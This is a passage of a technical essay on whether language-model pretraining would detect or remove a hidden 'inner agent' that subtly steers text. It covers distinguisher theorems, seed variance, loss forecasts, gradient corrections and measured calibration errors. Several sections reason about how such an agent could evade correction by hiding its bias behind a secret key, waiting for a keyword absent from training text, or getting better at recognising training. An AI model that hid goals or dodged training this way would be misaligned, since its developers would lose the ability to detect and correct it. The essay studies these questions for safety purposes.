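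The conclusion that pretrained models are calibrated depends on an assumption, only partly proved, that pretraining leaves no "easy wins", meaning improvements the model could easily learn. A tilt over whole answers is also easy to apply one token at a time only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to fall in each class. It can't do this when it must reason at length to reach its answer. Tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters were broadly consistent with this account.

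The condition seems to count against a hidden agent. To make every paragraph look like the better of two, an agent must estimate at every token how well each continuation is likely to score. Steering that requires such foresight may be hard to produce, but a model that produces it is already computing the estimates a correction would need to undo it.

### From a successful test to a lower loss

Cao and Vempala (2025) give the most general version of the reply in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They show how to use any distinguisher to build a better model. A distinguisher is a yes-or-no test, applied to the text so far and the next k tokens, that is meant to tell the model's continuations from real ones. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than the real ones, averaged over every position in real documents.

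First, divide each document into blocks of k tokens. There are k possible places to start, and for at least one of them the average advantage over the blocks is α or more. Then multiply the model's probability for every block that the test would flag by e^(−α), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The new model writes flagged blocks a little less often. Let d be 1 for a flagged block and 0 otherwise, and let Z be the old model's average of e^(−αd), which is the rescaling factor. On average, the loss on a block falls by:

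reduction = −ln Z − α × (flag rate on real text)

−ln Z ≥ 1 − Z ≥ α × (flag rate on the model's text) − α²/2

reduction ≥ α × α − α²/2 = α²/2

The third line holds because the two flag rates differ by at least α. A document of n tokens has at least n/(2k) blocks, so the loss falls by at least α²/(4k) nats per token.

The remaining step removes the need to know the test. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, and show that a somewhat larger one can contain both the original model and the correction. They then compare the lowest-loss network at one size with the lowest-loss network at the next size up. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), no test up to a chosen size has an advantage above ε against the smaller network, because otherwise the larger one could have used that test to reduce its loss further. Loss can't fall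 by that much at every step, so a randomly chosen starting size works at least 90% of the time.

Secrecy doesn't protect an agent, because the test only has to exist. Suppose the agent hides its bias with a secret key, as a watermark does. No outsider could write the test that exposes the bias, but a test containing the key still exists, and the theorem applies if that test is small enough.

Cao and Vempala also derive the limit that follows from KL divergence alone. If a model's loss is δ nats per token above the floor, then by Pinsker's inequality:

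α ≤ √(kδ/2)

With the smaller estimate of 0.075 nats for the 405-billion-parameter example, a test that examines one token could have an advantage of up to 0.19. For a test that examines 100 tokens, the formula gives 1.94. Since an advantage can't exceed 1, the formula sets no useful limit from 27 tokens onward. The table compares what each argument would need to exclude a given test.

| Advantage of the test | Tokens it examines | Loss that a correction would remove, at least | Distance from the floor needed to exclude it by KL alone |
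|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The figures in the last two columns always differ by a factor of eight, but they are measured from different baselines. To exclude the first test by KL alone, a model would have to be within 0.0002 nats of perfect prediction, hundreds of times closer than any model is likely to be. The other argument only requires it to be within 0.000025 nats of the best that a slightly larger network could do, however far the model is from perfect prediction.

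The guaranteed reduction is also much smaller than the loss a departure adds, all of which training could remove. If an agent raises the probability of its preferred words from 50% to 55% at one token in ten, a test that flags those words has an advantage of 0.5%. The guaranteed reduction is then 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token, but fully correcting the bias would save 0.0005. For an agent with 99.9% control of one token in a million, the guaranteed reduction is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and the true saving is 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 million times as much. The guarantee is especially small for rare departures because the theorem averages the advantage over all positions before squaring it.

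### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem assumes that someone has found the network with the lowest loss of all those allowed at a given size. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network, and today's language models are mostly transformers rather than recurrent networks. The sizes are also far beyond anything practical. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a test with 100 nodes that examines one token, and an advantage of 1%, the procedure starts with a network of more than 300 trillion nodes and allows it a number of steps that has over two million digits. The single correction in the lemma takes far less computation and is more relevant to real models.

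Some of that running time is probably unavoidable, because a fault can be easy to recognise and very hard to fix. Cao and Vempala's example is text of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", followed by the factors. A small test can multiply the proposed factors and check that they are prime. But no known practical method can find the factors of large enough numbers, so a model will get them wrong for lack of ability, and the test will catch it every time. The lemma's correction works here only by trying every possible continuation. This is no obstacle for a test that examines one token, since the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

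The advantage is an average over continuations of real documents, so the theorem doesn't cover Azazel or an agent that waits for a keyword absent from the training text. Even without an agent, models depart from human writing when they continue from their own output, and anyone can recognise this in a long enough sample. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Steven Cao, 2025) studies how generated text becomes more random and lower in quality as it gets longer. In models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as the smaller ones. During pretraining a model always continues a real document, so errors that build on its own earlier errors have little chance to affect its loss.

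Finally, the test has to be much smaller than the model. In the theorem, the model's size is the test's size multiplied by a very large factor. If an agent's choices depend on a judgement that takes a large part of the network to make, such as how a paragraph would affect a particular reader's politics, there may be no small test that recognises them. A cruder test might still detect part of the effect. For the better-of-two paragraphs, a test that only checks whether a paragraph is in the top half by the hidden standard would flag 75% of the model's paragraphs and 50% of real ones. The best correction based on that test would remove 0.14 of the 0.31 nats that the steering adds to the loss on each paragraph. But if no simple proxy correlates with the agent's judgement, the theorem does not apply.

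### When the machinery also helps prediction

An agent might survive because it is built from machinery the model needs, such as the long-term planning that Hubinger and colleagues expect in any good predictor of humans. Suppose this machinery lowers the loss by 0.002 nats per token by predicting what people will do, and the agent's slight bias raises it by 0.0005 nats. Deleting the whole mechanism would then raise the loss by 0.0015 nats per token, so a training process that could only keep it or delete it would keep both the machinery and the bias.

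Training could also produce a model that keeps the planning and cancels the bias, which would have a loss 0.0005 nats lower than the biased one. In a model of fixed size, though, cancelling the bias may use parameters that could have improved prediction elsewhere. The scaling formula with the 2024 Chinchilla constants gives a rough estimate that one extra parameter in the 405-billion-parameter example lowers the loss by about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats per token. The table gives the number of extra parameters that would offset the loss from each departure.

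| Departure | Extra loss, nats per token | Extra parameters that would save as much |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword with a probability of 10⁻¹² at every token | 10⁻¹² | 26 |
| 99.9% control of one token in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 180 million |
| Even choices moved from 50% to 55%, at one token in ten | 0.0005 | 13 billion |
| Every 100-token paragraph like the better of two | 0.0031 | 90 billion |

A correction is worth making if it needs fewer parameters than the limit in the last column. In a model this size, reading a single internal signal and subtracting its effect takes perhaps a few tens of thousands of weights. An ideal training process would therefore correct every departure in the table except the keyword, with a break-even point around 10⁻⁹ nats per token. If the signal serves only the agent, even the keyword would be worth removing, because training can cut the signal off by setting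 existing weights to zero, which uses no extra parameters.

These figures are rough, since the formula describes the loss training achieved at each size, not the lowest possible loss. The trend with size is probably more reliable. In the 1-billion-parameter example, each extra parameter reduces loss by about 3,000 times as much, so correcting control of one token in a million would lower the loss overall only if the correction took fewer than about 56,000 parameters. Larger models have more capacity for small corrections, so shared machinery protects a departure less as models grow.

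A hidden agent would be best protected from training if its planning worked only because it cared about the outcome, since training could not then remove its bias without making the model's predictions worse. This is hard to rule out for a particular network. But to predict what a character will do, a model has to represent that character's goal, which changes from one document to the next. Machinery that plans equally well for a character and for the colleague he is deceiving doesn't depend on any one goal of its own, so training could probably remove the agent without removing the planning.

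## Whether a small departure would show in the loss curve, in tests or in the gradient

An ideal training process would correct almost every departure in the tables so far, but real training uses a finite amount of text, and the people running it see little more than loss figures and test scores. A departure far too small to show in those figures can still produce a steady correction in the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight.

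### Differences between training runs

To notice a departure in the loss curve, an engineer has to know what the loss would have been without it. One way to find out is to retrain the model with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. But losses differ between such runs even when nothing is wrong.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens five times, each with a different random seed. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats per token, and almost all of that came from the seed rather than the limited size of the test set. The seed's effect was up to three times as large with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights.

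Other measurements are of the same order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives figures between 0.0002 and 0.0032 across three samples of text for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the training settings. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. Repeat runs in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) with the same nominal seed had final losses up to 0.0029 apart, presumably because parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order.

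Suppose an engineer trains n models with an agent and n without. With a standard deviation of 0.0027, the standard error of the difference between the two average losses is 0.0027 × √(2/n). The table gives the n at which the extra loss from each departure equals three standard errors.

| Departure | Extra loss, nats per token | Runs needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% control of one token in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 million |
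| Even choices moved from 50% to 55%, at one token in ten | 0.0005 | 525 |
| Every 100-token paragraph like the better of two | 0.0031 | 14 |
| Every 100-token paragraph like the best of ten | 0.067 | 1 |

No company would train 14 copies of its largest model for this purpose. The variation may be smaller in very large models, but detecting the slight bias with one run of each kind would require a standard deviation below about 0.0001. The engineer would also need a group of models known to have no agent. If the same training recipe produces an agent whatever the seed, every run has the same extra loss, and comparing the runs would not reveal it.

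Engineers also tend to ignore differences this small. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the starting weights or the order of the text moved a small model's loss curve by an average of 0.011 or 0.016 nats over training. They note that researchers comparing training algorithms routinely treat differences of about 0.01 as meaningful. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) excludes a run as abnormal only if its loss exceeds the median by more than 0.01 nats per byte, or roughly 0.05 nats per token.

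Large disturbances attract attention, but they have ordinary causes, so an engineer who saw a spike in the loss would have little reason to suspect an agent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden loss spikes and unusual test scores. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), spikes appeared when the learning rate was very high and stayed constant.

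### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers also predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. If the large model contained an agent and the smaller ones did not, its loss would be higher than predicted.

The best forecasts of a model's loss are very accurate. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one model in the open Delphi series, reports that the team predicted the loss of its largest model to within 0.2%. The team published the forecast in advance, based on runs that used less than a three-hundredth of that model's computing power. At a loss of around 2 nats, 0.2% is about 0.004 nats.

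That was a particularly good result. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecasts for seven large runs missed by 0.018 nats on average. A machine-learning system that used the small runs to correct a standard scaling formula missed by 0.009 nats on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run. The error also depends on the choice of formula. When Ajroldi's team predicted the losses of models with 1.7 billion parameters, the typical error was 0.017 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.006 with a newer one in which the effects of model size and data interact.

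An agent that made every paragraph like the best of ten drafts would probably be detectable with forecasts of this quality, but one that picked the better of two would not, and neither would the slight bias or the rare takeover.

A small departure is easier to detect in the shape of the loss curve than in its height. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) divides each model's loss curve by its final loss and plots it against the fraction of training completed. In the later part of training, the rescaled curves of models of different sizes agree more closely than the original curves of two models that differ only in random seed. Bergsma (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, proposed using deviations from the common curve as an early sign of training faults. This method could reveal a departure that began partway through a run, but dividing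 by the final loss would hide one that raised the loss by the same proportion throughout.

### How much text a statistical test needs

A loss curve is a poor way to detect small departures because it mostly measures the randomness of the text. A better reference would make much smaller departures detectable in the same text.

Suppose a tester knew the true probabilities. For each token of human text, let d be the model's penalty minus the penalty under the true probabilities:

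d = ln p − ln q

The average of d is the KL divergence, δ. If the model's probabilities are the true ones with a small tilt of strength λ towards some feature f, then d = ln Z − λf, which has a variance of λ²Var(f). The extra loss δ is about half of this, so the variance of d is 2δ. For n independent tokens:

standard error of the average = √(2δ/n)

δ = 3√(2δ/n), which gives n = 18/δ

When δ is 10⁻⁴ nats per token, 180,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, are enough. The difference then adds up to 18 nats, so the text is typically about 66 million times as probable under the true probabilities as under the model.

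Showing only that the model's probabilities are wrong takes a quarter as much text. If the probabilities were right, d would average −δ rather than zero. The observed average is twice as far from −δ as from zero, so n = 4.5/δ.

Someone who had both sets of probabilities could compare them directly, without any text. The calculation is useful because it gives how much text contains enough evidence to correct the model.

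Now suppose the tester knows what the average loss should be but has no reference for individual tokens. If the penalty varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, then:

δ = 3 × 2.5/√n, which gives n = (7.5/δ)²

For the same δ of 10⁻⁴, this is about 5.6 billion tokens, over 30,000 times as many. A surprising word raises the penalty under the true probabilities and under the model by almost the same amount, so taking the difference token by token cancels that variation, while comparing averages leaves it in.

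The assumed 2.5 nats is plausible for single tokens, whose penalties range from almost zero for predictable ones to five nats or more for surprising ones. But the calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, which is a more serious error. The test-set results of Ajroldi and colleagues imply that the average loss on a passage of about 4,100 tokens varies with a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats, whereas independent tokens would give only 0.04. Some documents are harder to predict than others from beginning to end, so each further token from the same document adds less information. At 0.29 nats per passage, the tester would need about 300 billion tokens. The 0.29 figure comes from a small model, and Ajroldi's team found less variation in larger ones.

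Testing two models on the same passages removes most of this variation. If their penalties for a typical token differed by 0.3 nats, and those differences were independent, about 80 million tokens would be enough to measure a gap of 10⁻⁴ nats. But the measured gap would also include the effect of the random seed, which is 0.0027 nats, or 27 times the departure. Testing on more text would not reduce that effect.

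### Tests without the true probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so in practice a tester needs either a better predictor or a specific departure to look for. A better predictor shows that some of a model's loss was reducible, as the newer OpenAI models did for the older ones, but it doesn't separate a departure from the older model's other errors.

A tester who suspects a particular bias can detect it with much less text. For the bias that moves even choices between a warmer and a cooler word from 50% to 55%, the tester can add up the probabilities the model gives to the warmer word and compare the total with how often people wrote it. This doesn't require knowing the true probability of any individual word. The standard deviation of each choice is 0.5 and the bias is 0.05, so detecting the bias at three standard errors takes (3 × 0.5/0.05)², or 900 choices. At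 one choice in ten tokens, that is 9,000 tokens, which matches the 4.5/δ formula.

The tester needs to know which words to count. Among a million harmless features, about 1,350 would exceed three standard errors by chance. Requiring six standard errors would remove nearly all these false alarms but quadruple the text needed, to 36,000 tokens. If the agent chose its preferred words with a secret 100-bit key, the tester could require twelve standard errors, which takes about 144,000 tokens. That is still very little text, but the tester would have about 10³⁰ possible keys to try.

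Ordinary benchmarks are less sensitive than a test of this kind, especially when they score only final answers. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divided the spread of scores among different models by the amount a single model's score fluctuates near the end of training. For models with a billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems, this ratio was 1.9 when they scored whether the answer was right and 88.6 when they scored the probability the model gave to the correct solution. Right-or-wrong scoring discards most of the evidence because a small change in probability often leaves the chosen answer the same.

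Comparing a suspect model's answers with those of a rerun doesn't help much either. Van der Wal's team measured how closely the answers of models trained with different seeds agreed, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored about 0.5, although their overall accuracy was similar. A tester would therefore find many differences between two models even if neither contained an agent.

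### The correction in the gradient

Gradient descent doesn't need to know the true probabilities or suspect anything in particular. To see why, consider how a model produces its probabilities. It first computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the scores:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If token k comes next, the penalty is −ln qₖ, which equals −zₖ + ln Σ e^(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to the score of token i gives:

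gradient for token i = qᵢ − yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The average of yᵢ over everything people write after the same opening is the true probability pᵢ. The average gradient is therefore qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero for every token only when the model's probabilities qᵢ are correct.

In the earlier example, the text continues with "yes" 80% of the time, but the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. When "yes" comes next, the gradient for its score is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. When "no" comes next, the gradient is 0.7. The average is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.1, which is the model's 70% minus the true 80%. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for "yes". Nobody has to know the true 80%, because "yes" and "no" already occur in the text in the right proportions.

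The same calculation works for a tilt. Suppose a setting inside the network controls the strength λ of an agent's tilt towards a feature f, so that each score is ln pᵢ + λfᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for λ is Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)fᵢ, and its average is:

model's average of f − text's average of f ≈ λVar(f)

The average gradient equals the shift that the tester measured by counting. When the even choice moves from 50% to 55%, the average gradient is 0.05 and the extra loss is 0.005 nats. With a tenth of the shift, the average gradient is 0.005 but the extra loss is only 0.00005 nats, because the extra loss falls with the square of the shift. As the shift shrinks, its effect on the loss curve therefore falls much faster than its effect on the gradient, although a smaller shift still takes more text to correct because the gradient is noisy.

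As in Cao and Vempala's theorem, a secret key doesn't protect the agent. Training calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network, including whatever part stores and applies the key. If weakening that part would improve the predictions, the gradient for its weights points toward weakening it. This is the main advantage of gradient descent over an outside tester, who sees only the probabilities.

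### The evidence in a whole training corpus

Even a perfect learner can correct only what the text gives it evidence about. Applying the 18/δ formula to the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B gives:

δ = 18 / (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² nats per token

Below roughly this level, even the whole corpus is too small to distinguish the departure from chance. The next table compares how much text is needed to reveal each departure with how much is available. The 18/δ formula is exact only for small tilts, so the figures for choosing the better of two paragraphs and for the rare takeover use the actual variance of d.

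| Departure | Tokens needed at three standard errors | Times over in 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100-token paragraph like the better of two | 9,600 | 1.6 billion |
| Even choices moved from 50% to 55%, at one token in ten | 36,000 | 430 million |
| 99.9% control of one token in a million | 9 million | 1.7 million |
| A keyword with a probability of 10⁻¹² at every token | 18 trillion | 0.9 |

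The third row corresponds to nine occasions on which the agent would have taken control but the human text continued normally. In the last row, people never write the keyword, so d is the same at every token and has no standard error. The row gives the amount of text at which the total difference reaches 18 nats. If the model's probability for the keyword were correct, the keyword would be expected to appear 18 times in that much text, so its complete absence would be strong evidence against the model.

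A corpus of this size therefore contains almost exactly enough evidence to correct the commenter's keyword once, and enough to correct each of the other departures more than a million times.

The limit is somewhat too low, because the calculation assumes a known departure, while a learner has to find one among many possibilities. To pick out one useful change among 400 billion weights, the learner would need about 7.3 standard errors instead of three, which raises the limit to about 7 × 10⁻¹² nats. Repeated documents and other dependence between tokens would raise it further. Even so, the capacity estimate showed that a correction needing extra parameters stops being worthwhile below about 10⁻⁹ nats. As departures get smaller, lack of capacity would therefore usually prevent their correction before lack of evidence did.

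### Why real training falls short of the limit

Training estimates each gradient from a batch of text, so the estimate contains random sampling noise. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used the size of this noise to predict how large a batch is worth using, since a bigger batch brings little benefit once the average gradient clearly exceeds the noise. If a departure is widespread, a single batch is enough to show the bias clearly. A batch of 4 million tokens contains about 400,000 of the even choices, and the average gradient on them is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.0008.

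Batch noise alone wouldn't waste the evidence about weaker departures, because a small consistent push adds up over many updates while the noise partly cancels. The difficulty is that training doesn't simply add up the evidence and make one correction at the end. For plain gradient descent, if V is Var(f) averaged over all tokens and η is the learning rate, each update changes the strength of the tilt like this:

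new λ = (1 − ηV) × old λ + noise

The tilt shrinks to about a third of its strength in 1/(ηV) updates. A feature that matters at one token in ten has a V 100,000 times as large as a similar feature that matters at one in a million. If the common feature's tilt took ten updates to shrink this much, the rare feature's tilt would take a million. The Delphi model described by Marin Community was trained for only 53,131 updates. This difference in speed is one reason to expect models to learn common patterns first, as in Michaud's theory of separate skills.

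The noise term also keeps λ fluctuating around zero. With B independent tokens in each batch, these fluctuations add about ηV/(4B) nats to the loss, so a high learning rate and small batches leave more error. Consistent with this, when Ajroldi and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training, the loss fell in every setting they describe, and it generally fell more where the learning rate had been high or the batches small. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise predicts loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula by including batch size and the number of updates. But the fluctuations are random, so they wouldn't push the output steadily towards an agent's goal.

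Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise but leaves less time for late corrections. In the Delphi recipe, the rate falls linearly to zero over the last fifth of training. The final 1% of updates, about 530 of them, together move the weights only as far as about 13 updates at the full rate. A departure that appeared then would probably survive, but a large one is unlikely to appear so late because these same small updates would have to create it.

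Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides the average gradient for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with a consistent gradient of 0.000001 moves about as fast as one with a consistent gradient of 1. This greatly helps training correct rare departures if some weights serve only the agent. With common settings for Adam's averages, one isolated gradient eventually moves such a weight about six times as far as an ordinary update, however small the gradient was. In a batch of 4 million tokens, an occasion for the agent to act that arises at one token in a million comes up about four times, so most updates include at least one.

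The rescaling has two limits. First, if a weight is also used for common patterns, their gradients determine its typical gradient size, so the agent's small contribution is not amplified relative to theirs. Second, Adam adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, with a reference value of 1.85 × 10⁻⁸ in the Delphi recipe. If a weight affected only the score of the commenter's keyword and had a gradient of 10⁻¹², it would move about 18,000 times more slowly than normal. The keyword would be hard to remove in practice even if the corpus contained ten times as much evidence against it.

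Number formats could cause a similar problem. The 16-bit format used for most calculations in training rounds each number by up to about 0.4%, so an update smaller than that would often leave a weight stored this way unchanged. The Delphi recipe avoids this by keeping the main copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which is accurate to better than one part in ten million. It still does its calculations in 16 bits, but the rounding errors are small relative to each gradient and should mostly average out.

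These shortfalls rule out a precise threshold for real training, but training would probably still correct the common departures. The slight bias and the choice of the better of two paragraphs produce consistent gradients in every batch, and the corpus contains hundreds of millions of examples that count against them. Training is less certain to correct control of one token in a million, because that depends on whether the weights involved are also used for other predictions.

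A strong gradient against a departure doesn't determine what replaces it. Suppose an agent tries to act only after training but sometimes mistakes a training document for a real opportunity. Each mistake produces a gradient that favours any change to the weights that would have prevented it. Weakening the agent would prevent the mistake, but so would making the agent better at recognising training. Weakening it seems the simpler change, since recognising the right moment takes extra machinery. But a good predictor already has to infer a lot about where its text comes from, so part of that machinery may already exist. The gradient is therefore much better evidence that an agent would stop acting on ordinary training text than that it would disappear.

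## Departures found in real models, and whether an inner agent would explain them

Researchers have measured several systematic differences between pretrained models' predictions and the text they learned to predict. If an inner agent caused one of these differences, the errors should favour the same outcome across unrelated documents. Instead, the measured errors depend mostly on how common things are in the training text.

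### Text that gets more random as it gets longer

A model that had learned the true distribution would write text exactly as unpredictable as people's, so the average entropy of its next-token probabilities while it writes would equal its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that models of the time failed this test, because the entropy of each new token rose as their text got longer. Cao tested much larger models to see whether the failure shrinks with size.

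The experiment used models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text. There were 5,000 examples of each kind of text, with samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human-written versions, but their entropy kept rising over their own continuations.

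The calibration error is the gap between the two averages. It scales roughly as a power of model size, and the table gives the exponent.

| Text | Predicted from token frequencies | Older models (Pythia, Llama 2) | Newer models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

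At −0.13, a model ten times as large has an error only 26% smaller. At −0.35, the error is 55% smaller.

Average loss did not reveal this drift, because it measures only a model's predictions after text that people wrote. A small loss also does not rule out large drift in long outputs. By the 2019 result, if a model has a KL divergence of ε, the entropy of the t-th token it writes can be wrong by as much as ε + √(εt). For ε = 0.1 and t = 1,000, this worst case is about 10 nats, nearly the entropy of a uniform random choice among 50,000 tokens.

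Cao's explanation relies on rare words and phrases rather than goals. Human text contains a huge number of these, so a model has to give each of them some probability, and sooner or later it writes one where it doesn't belong. The text then looks unlike anything in training, so the next predictions become less certain and another odd token becomes more likely. In a simplified version, a model is trained on m tokens and derails whenever it writes one that appeared only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). This chance hardly falls with more data for ordinary text, where α is close to 1, but falls as m^(−1/3) for code, where α is about 1.5.

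These predictions, shown in the table, correctly put code well ahead of prose, though Cao notes that three data sets are too few to establish the relationship. The hypothesis of an inner agent does not obviously predict any of this, because the agent would need some reason to make text vaguer at a rate that depends on how often people use rare tokens.

The finding is still awkward for the argument that training removes recognisable departures, because a correction exists that would lower the loss. Let H be the total entropy of the passages a model writes, L its total loss on human passages, and V the variance of ln q over its own passages. Raise the probability of every whole passage to the power 1 + b and rescale. For small b:

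change in loss ≈ b(L − H) + b²V/2

largest reduction ≈ (H − L)²/(2V)

Suppose a model's writing has 0.3 nats more entropy per token than its loss, which adds up to 300 nats over a 1,000-token passage, and that ln q varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 300 nats. The reduction is then 300²/(2 × 300²), or 0.5 nats per passage, which is 0.0005 nats per token. This is the same as for the slight bias in word choice, even though readers could see this fault in the writing.

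The correction is hard to apply because it works on whole passages. Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens each token's probabilities separately, reduces the entropy but raises the loss. Cao proved that a model could close the gap without raising its loss by adjusting each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. But this is impractical because it needs a separate predictor of future uncertainty for every candidate token at every step. Training has probably left this departure in place because models lack the foresight to correct it, whereas a model with an agent that steers whole paragraphs would already have that foresight.

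### Rare sentences and scrambled ones

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a network with the design of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated whatever it wrote as the language. Then they trained new networks on a million of its sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sentence x, they compared the new model's probability q with the true probability p:

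error(x) = ln q(x) − ln p(x)

The models underestimated the probability of most of the test sentences. Any imperfect model would do so on average, because the average of this error over sentences from the language is minus the KL divergence. The results showing which sentences lost probability and where it went are more informative.

The rarer a sentence was, the more the model underestimated its probability. Length may explain part of this, since longer sentences are less probable and the error adds up over their tokens. The missing probability hadn't gone to the most common sentences. To find out where it had gone, LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, up to 30 times each. The model gave the badly damaged versions more probability than they had in the language. Training on 30 million new sentences reduced the underestimates,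 but for most test sentences the improvement had nearly stopped by the end.

In this experiment the average loss would show the total error, because the floor is known exactly, but not that rare sentences had lost probability to scrambled ones. The likely explanation is again limited training data. A small sample of a language doesn't determine exactly which unseen sentences belong to it, so a network trained on one spreads probability too evenly. Making scrambled sentences slightly more probable would serve no obvious goal.

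The models were small and the training text tiny by current standards. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar result in newer models that generate graphs, meaning networks of linked points, instead of sentences. On one data set, the models ranked common patterns by frequency almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91) but did much worse on rare ones (0.42). Nearly all the missing probability came from rare patterns, some of which the models never produced. Graphs aren't ordinary text, so this supports the 2022 result but doesn't replicate it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that accuracy falls sharply on rare words but stays above chance even for words that occur only once. However, that test measures whether a model can use a word, not whether the model gives it the right probability.

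A mechanism inside large models also shifts probability between common and rare tokens. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied models of 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that each prediction splits approximately into two factors:

probability of a token ∝ (its overall frequency)^λ × (evidence from the context)

This is a tilt of the kind an agent might use, with the logarithm of a token's frequency as the favoured feature. A single direction in the network's final layer controls the tilt. Its strength, λ, is low after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and higher after "In this world, we can find the", where the context narrows down the next word less. When Liu and colleagues joined two unrelated Wikipedia articles, λ jumped at the join and fell again as the new subject became clear. In shuffled text, λ stayed high.

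The direction is absent from untrained networks and forms within the first few thousand training steps. Real training can therefore build a single control that shifts every prediction, but this control depends on how informative the context is. Relying on overall frequency when the context offers little information is good prediction. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether an imperfect setting of λ causes errors like the ones in the artificial language.

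### False facts that good prediction produces

Some behaviour that looks like deception comes from a model making its best prediction without the relevant knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

People nearly always write a date after "Her birthday is". If a base model hasn't learned the person's birthday during pretraining, it minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates an equal probability, for a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. When sampled, it then writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365. If it gave most of its probability to "I don't know", it would make fewer false statements but have a higher loss, because people rarely write that there.

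Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result, for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and answers such as "I don't know". The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of the N training examples that contain the only answer to their question anywhere in the data:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

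The bound holds with probability at least 99%. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, meaning they appear exactly once, and each birthday has 364 wrong answers, a base model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much probability belongs to things the sample has missed. The rare tokens that derail a long text in Cao's simplified model are also singletons.

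The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers with how often people write those answers. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales those answers' probabilities up or down together, so training pushes it towards zero. A base model that avoided these errors would therefore have to be miscalibrated. They cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

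The average loss includes the effect of the missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model will state falsehoods as fact. These errors aren't departures in the sense used here, because a model that doesn't know the date can't make a better prediction. But they show that strange or harmful output from a base model is poor evidence of a hidden goal.

### Dispositions that ordinary text doesn't reveal

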